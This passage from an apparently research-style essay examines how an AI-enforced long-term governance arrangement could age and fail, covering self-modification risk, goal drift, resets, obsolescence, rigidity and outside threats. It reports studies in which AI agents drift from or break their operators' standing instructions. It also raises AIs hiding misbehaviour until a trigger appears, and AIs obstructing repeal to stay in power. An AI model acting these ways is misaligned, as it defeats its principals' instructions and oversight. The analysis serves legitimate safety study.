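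Staging also delays urgent repairs. CrowdStrike sends this type of update quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, and a computer that waits a week for protection is exposed in the meantime. The best rollout speed therefore depends on whether the fault or the update is more dangerous, much as the best interval between repairs does.

### A billion self-modifications

An AI that can change its own program could make far more updates than any company does today. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, the writer Brian Tomasik quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is "*guaranteed* to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications", because each change carries a new, independent risk of failure.

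If each change has a probability ε of ruining the system, the chance of surviving n changes is (1 − ε)^n, or about exp(−εn).

| Risk per change | Chance of surviving a billion changes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37% |
| 7 in 10 billion | 50% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 90% |

For an even chance of survival, the risk per change must therefore be below 7 in 10 billion. Testing updates one at a time couldn't establish a risk that low, for the same reason that watching a few machines can't confirm a tiny hazard rate.

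The arithmetic is correct, but near-certain failure follows only if the risk per change doesn't fall fast enough. If the AI gets better at checking its changes, the total risk over all of them could be finite, as with Sandberg and Armstrong's growing number of copies. The argument also counts only changes that do irreversible damage. Suppose one change in 1,000 is harmful. The system would still have at least an even chance of surviving a billion changes if tests and rollback stopped all but about 7 in 10 million of the harmful ones in time, though that is an extraordinary standard for any testing procedure.

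An arrangement might not need a billion changes, either. Its founders could limit it to one major update a year. It could then have an even chance of lasting a million years with a risk of 7 in 10 million per update, a thousand times the risk allowed with a billion changes. However, it would adapt more slowly to new threats.

### Proving that a change is safe

Yudkowsky proposes that the AI prove each change correct before making it. The designers define a property in a formal language that every future version must have. For each change, the AI must prove that the new version still has this property, and a simple program checks every step of the proof. If a step fails, the change doesn't go ahead.

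Proofs would change how the risk builds up. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the designers stated the wrong property or that the checker has a flaw, and that proofs rule out every other way a change could go wrong. The system then has at least a 95% chance of surviving a billion changes, because the designers take that 5% risk once rather than with every change. In bathtub-curve terms, proof replaces a recurring hazard with a possible defect present from the start. Yudkowsky acknowledges that many other risks would remain.

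Tomasik doubts that such proofs are feasible for the kind of AI people are likely to build. Today's leading systems learn their behaviour, and their inner workings are hard to interpret. He suspects there may be a basic trade-off between a system's capacity for open-ended learning and how easy it is to prove things about it. A system may also be unable to verify that it would approve of a more intelligent successor. If several AI systems compete, the pressure to improve quickly could lead them to skip the proofs.

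In 2026, AI agents wrote computer-checked versions of some very long mathematical proofs, so the length of a proof is a much weaker objection than it was when Tomasik wrote.

These achievements don't resolve his main doubts, because mathematicians already knew exactly what they wanted to prove. Nobody has defined as precisely what it means for an AI to interpret a constitution as its founders intended. Tomasik adds that a future AI may be a society of interacting parts without a single set of goals, in which case there might be nothing definite to preserve.

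Proof is more promising for the conventional software around the AI. Engineers could prove that a program never reads beyond the end of its data, which would have prevented the CrowdStrike crash. They could also prove that a program loads only approved weights, or that no single official can change those weights. But a proof is only useful if the specification is right. CrowdStrike used a program to check every update before release, and that program approved the July update because it was built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply all 21 inputs.

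### Faults that nobody notices

People can repair only the faults they notice. EPRI calls a fault hidden if it affects equipment that normally stands idle, such as an emergency pump, because operators may not discover it until they need the equipment. If such a pump fails at a rate of 10% a year and staff test it annually, it is out of action without anyone knowing about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to about 0.4%.

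The stored original AGI in MacAskill's scheme is also standby equipment, so it has to be tested on realistic cases to check whether it can still judge its successors well.

Missed faults can also make a well-maintained system wear out. Suppose a system develops one fault a year, and inspectors find and perfectly repair 99% of them. Each fault they miss adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly hazard rate. The missed faults accumulate, so the hazard rate rises with age, and the system has a half-life of about 400 years. If inspectors find 99.9%, they miss a tenth as many faults, but the half-life rises to only about 1,460 years, less than four times as long.

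EPRI found that even a full set of recommended maintenance jobs commonly gives little or no protection against perhaps 10% of the ways a component can fail. Adding a second inspection helps less than it would if the two were independent, because faults that escape the first are often hard to find in general. Two independent inspections that each find 90% of faults would together miss 1%. EPRI estimates that the second might catch only 70% or 80% of the faults the first missed, which would leave 3% or 2% of all faults undiscovered.

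The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier AI models are becoming harder to monitor. If this trend continues, replacing an AI judge with a more capable one could reduce the share of faults that inspectors find, even if the new judge makes fewer mistakes. But more capable models may also be better inspectors. Anthropic later gave two of its models the code containing the Claude Code reasoning bug, along with the related code they needed, and only the newer one found the bug. The share of faults missed in the future depends on whether inspection improves faster than the systems being inspected become harder to understand.

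### Who maintains the maintainer

Inspectors and repair systems also fail, so they need maintenance too. Suppose three independent programs maintain an archive's copies, any one of them can do the work alone, and each fails at a rate of 1% a year. If nobody replaces the failed programs, the last one stops after 183 years on average. After that, nothing repairs the archive, and it starts to wear out.

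Sandberg and Armstrong propose a tree of maintenance systems. The copies are the leaves, and each branch is a system that replaces lost copies. A higher-level system replaces faulty branches along with their copies, and further levels can do the same for the systems below them. The tree would have to grow taller, but only very slowly.

This only moves the problem up a level, because nothing above the top level can maintain it. The systems there could maintain each other, as neighbouring colonies do in Gács's self-repairing array. But his proof assumes that a fault never changes the rule a cell follows. A maintenance system with a fault in its own rules might replace healthy systems with faulty ones. Sandberg and Armstrong accept that flaws in how people build the tree would limit what it can achieve.

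A repair system is also dangerous because of the access it needs. CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect attacks early but can also crash the whole computer. Similarly, a system that can replace a faulty AI judge can also replace a working one. Founders could reduce this risk by requiring two out of three repair systems to agree before any replacement. If each wrongly flags a working judge once in 1,000 inspections, and their errors are independent, at least two would flag the same working judge in about 3 of every million inspections. However, two faulty repair systems could prevent the third from making a necessary repair.

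People could occupy the top level instead. After the crash, CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to review its code. For AI, Tomasik considers having a human approve every major action, but he doubts that the human would understand enough to form a sensible opinion. Voters already struggle to judge which policies would produce the results they want, and an advanced AI might present people with far harder decisions. People could then still stop a change, but they would have trouble telling which changes to stop.

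## Drift, obsolescence and growing rigidity

A system can age even if maintenance keeps every part in perfect condition. An AI's aims can drift as it learns. It can become obsolete if it stays the same while its surroundings change, until it no longer works in them. It can also grow rigid if each adaptation makes the next one harder. Error correction prevents none of these, and any of them counts as wear-out if it makes the hazard rate rise with age.

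### Why learning can change an AI's aims

An AI that enforces a constitution has to keep learning, because it will meet new technologies and new ways of breaking the rules. Whether this endangers its aims depends on how it stores them. If the aims are in a separate file, the AI can learn new facts without changing it, and ordinary error correction will keep the file intact. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* considers such a design possible, but points out that humans, the one known example of general intelligence, don't seem to work this way. Their values seem to consist of many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, all of which change with experience.

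Robin Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks that many parts of a large, complex system influence every decision, which makes it hard to isolate a small part that holds the values. He also thinks engineers might build AIs whose values are small, modular and shielded from changes elsewhere. He expects these AIs to drift much less than people do, though competition could still change which values have influence.

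A separate file solves only part of the problem, because its words refer to concepts that the AI has learned. Suppose the file gives every person one vote. Centuries later, people can run software copies of their minds, and one woman makes a thousand copies of herself. The file could be read as giving her one vote or 1,001. Its wording hasn't changed, but it is no longer clear who counts as a "person". The Forethought paper describes this as an especially difficult kind of drift.

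A simple model shows how drift can produce wear-out. Suppose each year of learning shifts an AI's aims by a random amount, and the arrangement fails when the total shift first exceeds the most its founders would tolerate. The standard deviation of each year's shift is one-tenth of that limit.

| Years since the start | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if nobody resets the AI | 0.3% | 9% | 31% | 63% |
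| Chance of failure with a reset every ten years | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Without resets, the hazard rate starts near zero and climbs to about 1.2% a year. With resets, it averages 0.03% a year, however long the arrangement has been running. In the model, the shifts have no preferred direction. If they instead favor one direction by 2% of the limit each year, the AI will pass the limit after about 50 years. A majority vote among many such AIs would cancel the random shifts but not the drift they share.

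Tomasik also warns that people can edit a computer's goals far more easily than a brain's, so advanced AI could speed up drift unless someone works hard to prevent it. He compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course, where a ball that falls in tends to stay. But values may drift a long way before they settle, so the ones that become permanent could look alien to people alive today.

### Resets, fresh judges and tests

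The Forethought paper's main remedies are to reset AI systems often and to ask fresh copies of the original for important judgments. Resets suit routine jobs best. An AI that checks customs forms can return to its tested state every night, but an AI doing research needs to remember last month's work. For jobs like research, the paper suggests experimenting to find the smallest change that gives a trusted AI the skill it needs, then testing the changed version thoroughly. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design.

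Someone also has to decide what loyalty means in a new situation. Each supervisor could interpret the constitution itself, or a central group of interpreters could do it for all of them. The paper favours central interpretation for complicated goals, because the institution could then devote a lot of resources to getting each ruling right. Supervisors would only need to check that an AI could predict the rulings fairly well and intended to follow them, and the AI could ask for a ruling in an unfamiliar case. Central interpretation creates a single point of failure, so the paper suggests using several interpreters, who would settle their disagreements before anyone acted on a ruling.

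Regular re-testing would put AIs through simulated crises. Testers at least as capable as the AI could anticipate how it might recognise a simulation, but they can't simulate everything. An AI could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which nobody can currently calculate but any computer could check. It could also wait for a situation that takes decades to unfold. The paper therefore recommends tools for reading an AI's internal computations, and close supervision whenever it receives an input that testers could not have produced.

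The testers may drift too, since they may have to study whatever changed the AI. If only some of them drift, the others can report the problem and reset everyone involved. Tools that detect changes in an AI's goals without showing the testers the cause would reduce this risk.

As a last resort, the institution can halt inquiry, perhaps by using weak AI systems to recognise and block troublesome arguments. Values that would not withstand philosophical scrutiny could then last as long as nobody scrutinised them.

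Resets, fresh judges and tests all depend on some copy noticing that something is wrong, but a flawed argument might persuade every copy. Suppose a constitution limits emergency powers to one year, and an official argues that a continuing emergency legally begins again each morning. If a weakness in the original AGI makes this argument convincing, its copies share that weakness. After a reset, they will hear the argument as if it were new and accept it again. Changing the order of the evidence won't help if the argument convinces them in any order.

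To block the argument, the institution needs a filter that can detect it without being susceptible to it. A narrow filter would miss new versions, but broadening it could keep nearly all the AIs away from ethics and philosophy, even though some practical questions, such as how to use a new technology safely, are partly philosophical. An institution that valued permanence above everything else might accept that restriction and govern badly for a very long time.

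The persuasive argument could also be correct. The Forethought paper allows that institutions that keep thinking about ethics might all come to behave similarly, perhaps because there are objective moral truths. In that case, an institution could preserve most other values only by refusing to think about them.

### Experiments on goal drift

Researchers have started to measure drift in AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents' weights stay fixed during these experiments, so any drift comes from the growing record of messages, actions and results that the agent reads before each step.

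In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that nudged it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to change. The researchers ran each test 20 times and scored drift from 0 to 1, based on how much less of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its assigned goal than it did without the nudges.

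With simple instructions, the agents seeking profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those seeking lower emissions between 0.25 and 0.37. Instructions that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. In a harder test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions, and they drifted more the longer the temporary phase lasted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64. Agents were worse at selling shares that no longer suited their goal than at buying ones that did.

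To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they filled the record with examples of the agent replying with nonsense, drift increased with the number of examples. This suggests that agents imitate their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

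Newer models do much better on the original test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) found almost no drift over 30 steps in models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. But when these models took over a fund from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction for the next ten steps, even though the original instructions were still in their context. Only GPT-5.1 consistently avoided this drift across the fund experiments.

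For an AI-enforced arrangement, this inherited drift is more worrying than the drift in the older models. A fresh copy of an AI judge has no history, but it may have to read its predecessors' rulings. If it imitates them, drift can continue after a reset. The interpreters in the Forethought paper might therefore need to judge some cases without seeing precedents.

Some agents also drift more readily in one direction than another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve programming requests in a row, with ten runs of each experiment. In one experiment, the agent had a standing instruction to favour speed over an extra security check, while comments in the code contained arguments for the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth request. It drifted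 much less when the instruction was to favour security and the comments contained arguments for speed.

GPT-5 mini had presumably learned in training to value security, and the comments gave it reasons to act on that value. Many people would prefer its choice to what its instructions said. But if the same thing happened to a constitution, the values from training would gradually replace the founders' rules, and a majority vote would not help because the copies would tend to favor the same values. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke the instruction about speed, though Grok drifted away from privacy in another experiment.

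An agent can also lose a rule when the record of a long task grows too large and software replaces the older parts with a summary. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, then asked them to do something the rule forbade. No agent broke a rule when it could see the full record. After one round of summarising, they broke the rules in 30% of cases, with rates from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Violations rose most for rules particular to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms, which the models often follow without instructions.

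When Chen's software put the exact rule back after each summary, using about 47 tokens (word fragments), violations fell to zero. This is a small working example of storing a system's aims separately from the rest of its memory. It works for a rule that fits in a sentence, but an AI still has to interpret the sentence, and copying it exactly doesn't determine what a word like "person" means.

### Whether agents fail more as a task goes on

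Agents can also fail at long tasks by making mistakes, without any change in their aims. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from the evaluator METR, which had tested agents on 170 tasks and measured each task's length by how long it takes a human. He found that a constant hazard rate per human-minute explained the results fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate implies an 80% success rate on tasks of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes. On this view, each agent has a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success.

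Ord changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that Gus Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter β below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A β below 1 means a falling hazard rate, so agents seemed to become less likely to fail the further they got.

However, the same curve can arise even if the hazard does not fall within any task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1% a minute, and half are hard, with 5% a minute. An agent would complete 80% of the ten-minute tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 39% of the four-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard, a 50% success rate at one hour would imply only 6% at four hours. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones,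 much as the sturdier airliners made Proschan's pooled failure rate fall. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that success rates at different task lengths can't distinguish between these explanations, but that repeated runs can, under certain assumptions. If the hazard is constant within each task, doing a one-hour task twice carries the same total risk as doing an equally difficult two-hour task once. For example, an agent that succeeds both times on 44% of one-hour tasks would also complete 44% of the two-hour tasks. If the hazard rises or falls within a task, two one-hour runs match a single task of some other length.

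| Hazard within a task | Task length at which one success is as likely as two successes at one hour |
|---|---|
| Falling (β = 0.5) | 4 hours |
| Constant (β = 1) | 2 hours |
| Rising (β = 2) | 1.4 hours |

Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data. For the leading models, the median estimates correspond to about 1.3 hours in the older release and 1.4 in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. No model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, the rise was statistically clear for all five leading models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one. But it was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people.

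The method assumes that runs are independent and that tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty. It also treats a long task as a short one that continues. If long tasks are harder for an agent, minute for minute, the results could look as if the agent deteriorates even though it doesn't. Researchers would have to test agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

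Whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a task affects how often operators should reset it. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour job, and its operator could instead divide the job among eight fresh agents that work for an hour each. If the handovers cause no errors, the chance of success rises to 92% with β = 2, stays at 50% with β = 1, and drops to 20% with β = 0.6. Resets help if agents deteriorate during a task, but they do harm if agents are most likely to fail at the start, just as replacing a sound disk drive does.

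### Becoming obsolete without changing

A system that never changes can still become less secure when someone discovers a weakness in it. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies don't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

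The affected software had not worn out or changed. A checksum would have confirmed that each copy was intact, yet every copy had the same weakness. In one sense the weakness was a defect present from the start, like those that cause early failures. But the danger it posed depended on what other people knew, so it could stay low for decades and then rise suddenly.

According to the joint statement, a cryptographic system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. Such a record is good evidence that the system can withstand attackers like those who have already tried, but weaker evidence that it can withstand AI models with abilities no earlier attacker had.

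An AI-enforced arrangement would probably rely on cryptography to confirm that orders are genuine and that nobody has replaced the stored AGI. Suppose it has three independent layers of protection, any one of which is enough, and each year there is a 2% chance that someone learns how to break a given layer. If nobody replaces broken layers, the last one fails after about 92 years on average, and the hazard rate rises with age, as in any redundant system without repair. If engineers replace each broken layer within a year on average, the average time until all protection fails rises to about 45,000 years.

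The engineers can't replace a broken layer until they know it is broken. In this case the companies found the weaknesses and told the US government, which gave defenders time to act. Both moved up the switch to newer standards in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. If an attacker had found the weaknesses and kept quiet, everyone else might have continued to trust the old methods.

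The layers also have to differ enough that one discovery doesn't break them all. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newer standards rest on different mathematical principles and don't share these weaknesses. That is a good reason to switch, but a general advance in AI mathematics could raise the risk to every layer at once.

### Freezing or updating

If founders freeze their arrangement, it will become obsolete, but if they let it update itself, it may drift. The obvious compromise is to freeze its aims and update its methods.

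This works well for cryptography, because engineers can replace an encryption method without reconsidering what the constitution means. It works much less well for the woman with a thousand copies, because no one can count votes without deciding who is a person. That decision changes the meaning of the arrangement's founding rule, or at least makes it more definite. Many updates will fall between these two cases. For example, an AI that learns to detect a new kind of weapon also has to learn what counts as one.

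The stored original AGI in MacAskill's scheme faces the same dilemma. It can't drift in storage, but its knowledge goes out of date. Someone has to brief it on all the relevant events it missed, and the briefing may shift its aims. Suppose that catching up on ten years of events shifts them as much as one year in service would, at the drift rate in the earlier model. After a century in storage, the briefing has a 0.2% chance of pushing the original past its founders' limit. The chance is 7% after three centuries and 32% after a thousand years.

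The original would still age, though far more slowly than an AI in continuous service. Founders could instead keep a more recent version that the original had approved. It would need less briefing, but any drift the original had missed would carry over into the next version, and the errors could accumulate across versions. If several copies of the original were briefed differently, their disagreements could reveal some of the damage, but not a shift that every truthful briefing would cause.

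An arrangement could avoid much of this by stopping the world from changing, which would keep the briefings short and prevent anyone from discovering new weaknesses. But it would have to control everyone's research, not just its own. Even the joint statement on cryptography notes that laboratories outside the United States also do research.

### Whether maintained systems become rigid

Even if an arrangement can update its methods without changing its aims, each update may be harder than the last. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that this happens to nearly all substantial software. Programmers add features and adapt the program to new hardware and customers, usually haphazardly, and parts that once worked separately come to depend on one another. Each change then requires more changes elsewhere, until the owners abandon the program and someone writes a new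 one. Programmers can refactor the program, which means tidying up its structure, but Hanson thinks this restores flexibility only for a while.

Hanson sees the same pattern in law. Legal systems become more complicated and harder to change, though rulers sometimes refactor them. The emperor Justinian had Roman law simplified and reorganised, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Hanson also cites evidence that older companies grow more slowly, even though their death rate doesn't rise with age.

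Rigidity could set in quite suddenly. Suppose that changing one part of a system forces changes in m other parts on average, and each of those forces m more. If m is below 1, the average total number of changes is 1/(1 − m), which rises steeply as m approaches 1.

| Further changes that each change forces (m) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total changes for one intended change | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

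As m approaches 1, a small increase in interdependence makes the system far harder to change. Refactoring lowers m, so owners can avoid this by refactoring faster than new dependencies appear.

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire replies to an earlier version of Hanson's claim. He agrees that unmaintained software decays, because old programs stop working on new systems, but he denies that maintenance itself makes software worse. His main example is the kernel of the Linux operating system, which its creator wrote for one type of personal computer. By the time of Lemire's essay, more than 14,000 programmers had contributed to its 20 million lines of code, and it ran much of the internet and was the basis for Android phones. He considers it thousands of times more flexible than the original version.

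Lemire credits modular design and thorough testing. If a phone has no sound, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control the sound chip, and programmers can repair or replace that code without understanding the rest. He concedes that a mistake at one level of a complex system can cause unexpected results at higher levels, which may limit how complex a system can become. But he sees no reason why an AI could not keep learning almost forever, and he expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

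Lemire's examples show that heavily modified software doesn't have to become rigid, but not how often it does, because Linux and the other programs he names are famous survivors. Hanson's evidence comes from discarded programs, but owners may discard an old program because a rival is cheaper or its original purpose has disappeared, not only because it has become rigid. Lemire suggests a better test, which is whether software under intense development ages faster than rarely changed software. He believes it ages more slowly, but gives no measurements.

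Both may be right about different systems. Linux has skilled maintainers, many users who notice faults, and parts that are easy to replace. A badly documented payroll program may have none of these advantages. An AI-enforced arrangement could have the resources for excellent maintenance, and AI programmers might do the tedious refactoring that people postpone. The arrangement's laws may be harder to refactor than its software, because simplifying their wording can change what they mean.

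### Rigidity without a competitor

Rigid software usually disappears because its users can switch to something better. A dominant arrangement might face no competitor, so it could survive despite being just as rigid. Hanson asks whether global governance would behave like an open field of competitors, which tends to keep innovating, or like a single ageing organisation. He doesn't settle the question but notes that weaker outside competition leaves rulers freer to fight one another, enrich themselves and suppress dissent.

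Such an arrangement could decay for a long time without collapsing. It could keep operating while failing to do its job, like the international organisations that Gray calls zombies.

Rigidity could also protect the founders' aims. If every change to the constitution forces a hundred others, a faction that wants to alter it will struggle, and so will an AI whose interpretation has drifted slightly. But rigidity hinders necessary changes as well as harmful ones. In the example with three layers of protection, suppose growing complexity raises the average time engineers need to replace a broken layer from one year to ten. The protection then lasts about 800 years on average instead of 45,000.

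Founders would therefore want rigid aims and flexible methods, and would need to keep the two separate in both the constitution and the software. A constitution that requires officials to verify every order leaves engineers free to choose how. But if it names a particular encryption method, engineers can't replace that method without an amendment. The harder the constitution is to amend, the longer everyone will have to rely on the method after it stops working.

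## Threats from outside the arrangement

Outside threats can end an arrangement even if its AI systems never drift and its maintenance never lapses. Operators can lower some of these risks with ordinary upkeep, such as shielding power lines from solar storms or storing fuel for a volcanic winter. Upkeep helps less against an enemy who studies the defences and responds to every improvement, and it can't prevent a change in the universe itself. Nor should it stop people who have the right to repeal the arrangement from doing so.

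### Natural catastrophes

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of human extinction or permanent collapse from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 this century, as Forethought reports in *AGI and Lock-in*. If the risk is constant, that is one in a million a year, with a half-life of about 690,000 years. Ord intends such estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, according to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

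Humanity's survival so far limits how high the true extinction rate could be. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the genus *Homo* for about two million. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates how likely such long survival would have been at various constant extinction rates.

| Yearly risk of natural extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of surviving 2 million years |
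|---|---|---|
| 1 in 14,000 | About 1 in a million | Effectively 0 |
| 1 in 87,000 | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 870,000 | 79% | 10% |
| 1 in a million (Ord's estimate) | 82% | 14% |

"An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" (2019) concludes that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus Homo suggests it is below 1 in 870,000. The true rate could be much lower than these limits.

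Only survivors can do this calculation, which might bias it. But a species that faced a high extinction rate and still survived to study its own fossils would usually have started studying them early, so its fossil record would be short. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried, the bias changed the limits by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if scientific observers need a very long and nearly fixed time to appear.

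Baum objects in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022) that early humans' survival is weak evidence about the resilience of modern civilisation, because they had no power grids or global supply chains. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they apply their limits only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen.

### Why machines face different natural risks

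An AI system with its own energy supply and widely spaced sites could survive much of what threatens people. Biological diseases would not infect it. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions endanger people everywhere mainly because dust can block sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that eat them. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and that copies elsewhere could replace any sites the disaster destroyed. An arrangement that still needed human technicians would be more vulnerable to these threats.

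Solar storms barely affect human bodies, but they can disrupt electricity networks, satellites and pipelines. Baum cites estimates that a storm as strong as the 1859 storm that disrupted telegraphs occurs every 100 to 500 years. Researchers have found evidence of even stronger storms in 660 BCE, 775 and 994, or about one every 900 years on average. The other intervals in this table come from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues.

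| Event | Average interval | Expected number in a million years |
|---|---|---|
| Solar storm like that of 1859 | 100 to 500 years | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Stronger solar storm | About 900 years | About 1,100 |
| Volcanic super-eruption | 17,000 to 1.1 million years | 1 to 59 |
| Asteroid at least 1 km wide | 500,000 years | 2 |
| Asteroid at least 5 km wide | 6 million years | 0.17 |
| Flood basalt (a vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | 0.03 |
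| Dangerous supernova | 100 million years | 0.01 |

If 1% of the stronger storms destroyed an arrangement, they would add a hazard of about 1 in 90,000 a year, eleven times Ord's figure for all natural risks to humanity. The 1% is invented, and Baum notes that nobody has explicitly studied whether such storms could cause a civilisation to collapse. Operators could lower the risk with shielding, spare transformers and sites that don't depend on one grid.

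Computers spread across many sites are still vulnerable if their supplies come from one place. Baum cites research that identifies seven locations where a volcanic eruption could do outsized economic harm, including Taiwan, a major producer of semiconductors. A natural event could also start a war. In 1967, a solar storm interfered with an American missile-warning station in Alaska, and US forces suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming it before an attack.

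### Opponents who adapt

Intelligent opponents choose where and when to strike. Suppose each entry point to a computer system has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. A random fault at one entry point has a 1% chance of meeting a flaw, but an attacker who can test them all has a 9.6% chance of finding at least one flaw among ten entry points and a 63% chance among a hundred. Extra sites protect an arrangement against fires but can give attackers more ways in. Sandberg and Armstrong add that a large collection of backups might become a tempting target for terrorists.

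Attackers can also wait until the defences are down. If a solar storm disables the defences for one week in a century, an attack at a random time has about a 1 in 5,200 chance of falling in that week, but an enemy who has prepared in advance can choose to attack then.

If failures occur randomly at a constant rate, a century without one is good evidence that the yearly hazard is below about 2%. A century without an attack is much weaker evidence that the risk of attack is low, because nobody may have had a reason to attack yet, or a rival may still be preparing. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of Japan, which almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated. It had reason to rearm when an American fleet arrived in 1853, a threat that could not have been predicted from the quiet years before it.

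As with the cryptographic weaknesses, the risk can rise suddenly while the arrangement stays the same. It also depends on the defences, because opponents look for ways around each improvement. The random-failure model allows for neither, so it doesn't apply. Humanity's long survival can't rule out a high risk from people either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious upper limit for natural causes.

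### Whether a dominant institution could outmatch its rivals

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman address this problem by assuming a dominant institution that starts with uncontested power, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible.

Loyal AI systems would run the institution's army, power stations and factories, so people could not bring it down by going on strike. They would have to actively do harm, and the institution could afford to watch for that. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match or exceed a human brain cost about $10 an hour, by the paper's estimate. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year. If computing prices fell sixfold each decade, near the slow end of the historical range, it would cost about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

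The authors doubt such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival military power, and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. It might also have to ban AI systems more capable than its own, because its watchers might not understand what a superior AI was doing.

They also expect a serious plot to need many steps, any of which could expose it. If each of 20 steps had an independent 90% chance of going unnoticed, the whole plot would have only a 12% chance. Opponents could improve these odds by choosing steps that the watchers handle badly, and a cyberattack might need few visible steps.

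The authors are unsure how much control the institution would need, mainly because of cybersecurity. Some hacks might cause worldwide damage only if power is centralised. This is a serious gap in the argument, because the institution depends on computers for its strength and its surveillance. It could divide control among separate systems, but those systems might disagree or compete.

Hanson (2022) argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality does not give anyone control of the world, since many immortal beings could go on competing. He thinks lasting domination by one power would require something like a single AI suddenly outgrowing everyone else, which he considers unlikely. This objection is stronger against predictions that a dominant institution will arise than against the claim that one is possible. *AGI and Lock-in* claims only that one is possible, and allows for dominance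 through an agreement among most of the world's powers.

### Repeal by those entitled to decide

People can also abolish an arrangement if its own rules allow it. The AI systems would be following those rules when they stood down, so this would not be a malfunction.

Even a small chance of repeal at each vote becomes a large one over many votes. Suppose citizens vote every 25 years on whether to keep a constitution, with a 2% chance of repeal each time. The constitution then has an even chance of lasting about 860 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the chance of repeal at each vote would have to be about 1 in 58,000.

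Maintenance should protect the vote and leave the result to the voters. If the AI systems made repeal harder in order to stay in power, the arrangement would have failed even though it continued. Opponents might also interfere with the procedure by falsifying votes or manipulating voters.

A working repeal procedure doesn't guarantee a real choice either. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that future rulers could design the AI systems that make up most of the population to endorse the regime. Such a population might never vote for repeal, so the low hazard rate would be evidence of control rather than satisfaction. But MacAskill also notes that even a dictator could later reflect and give up power.

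### The Sun's deadline

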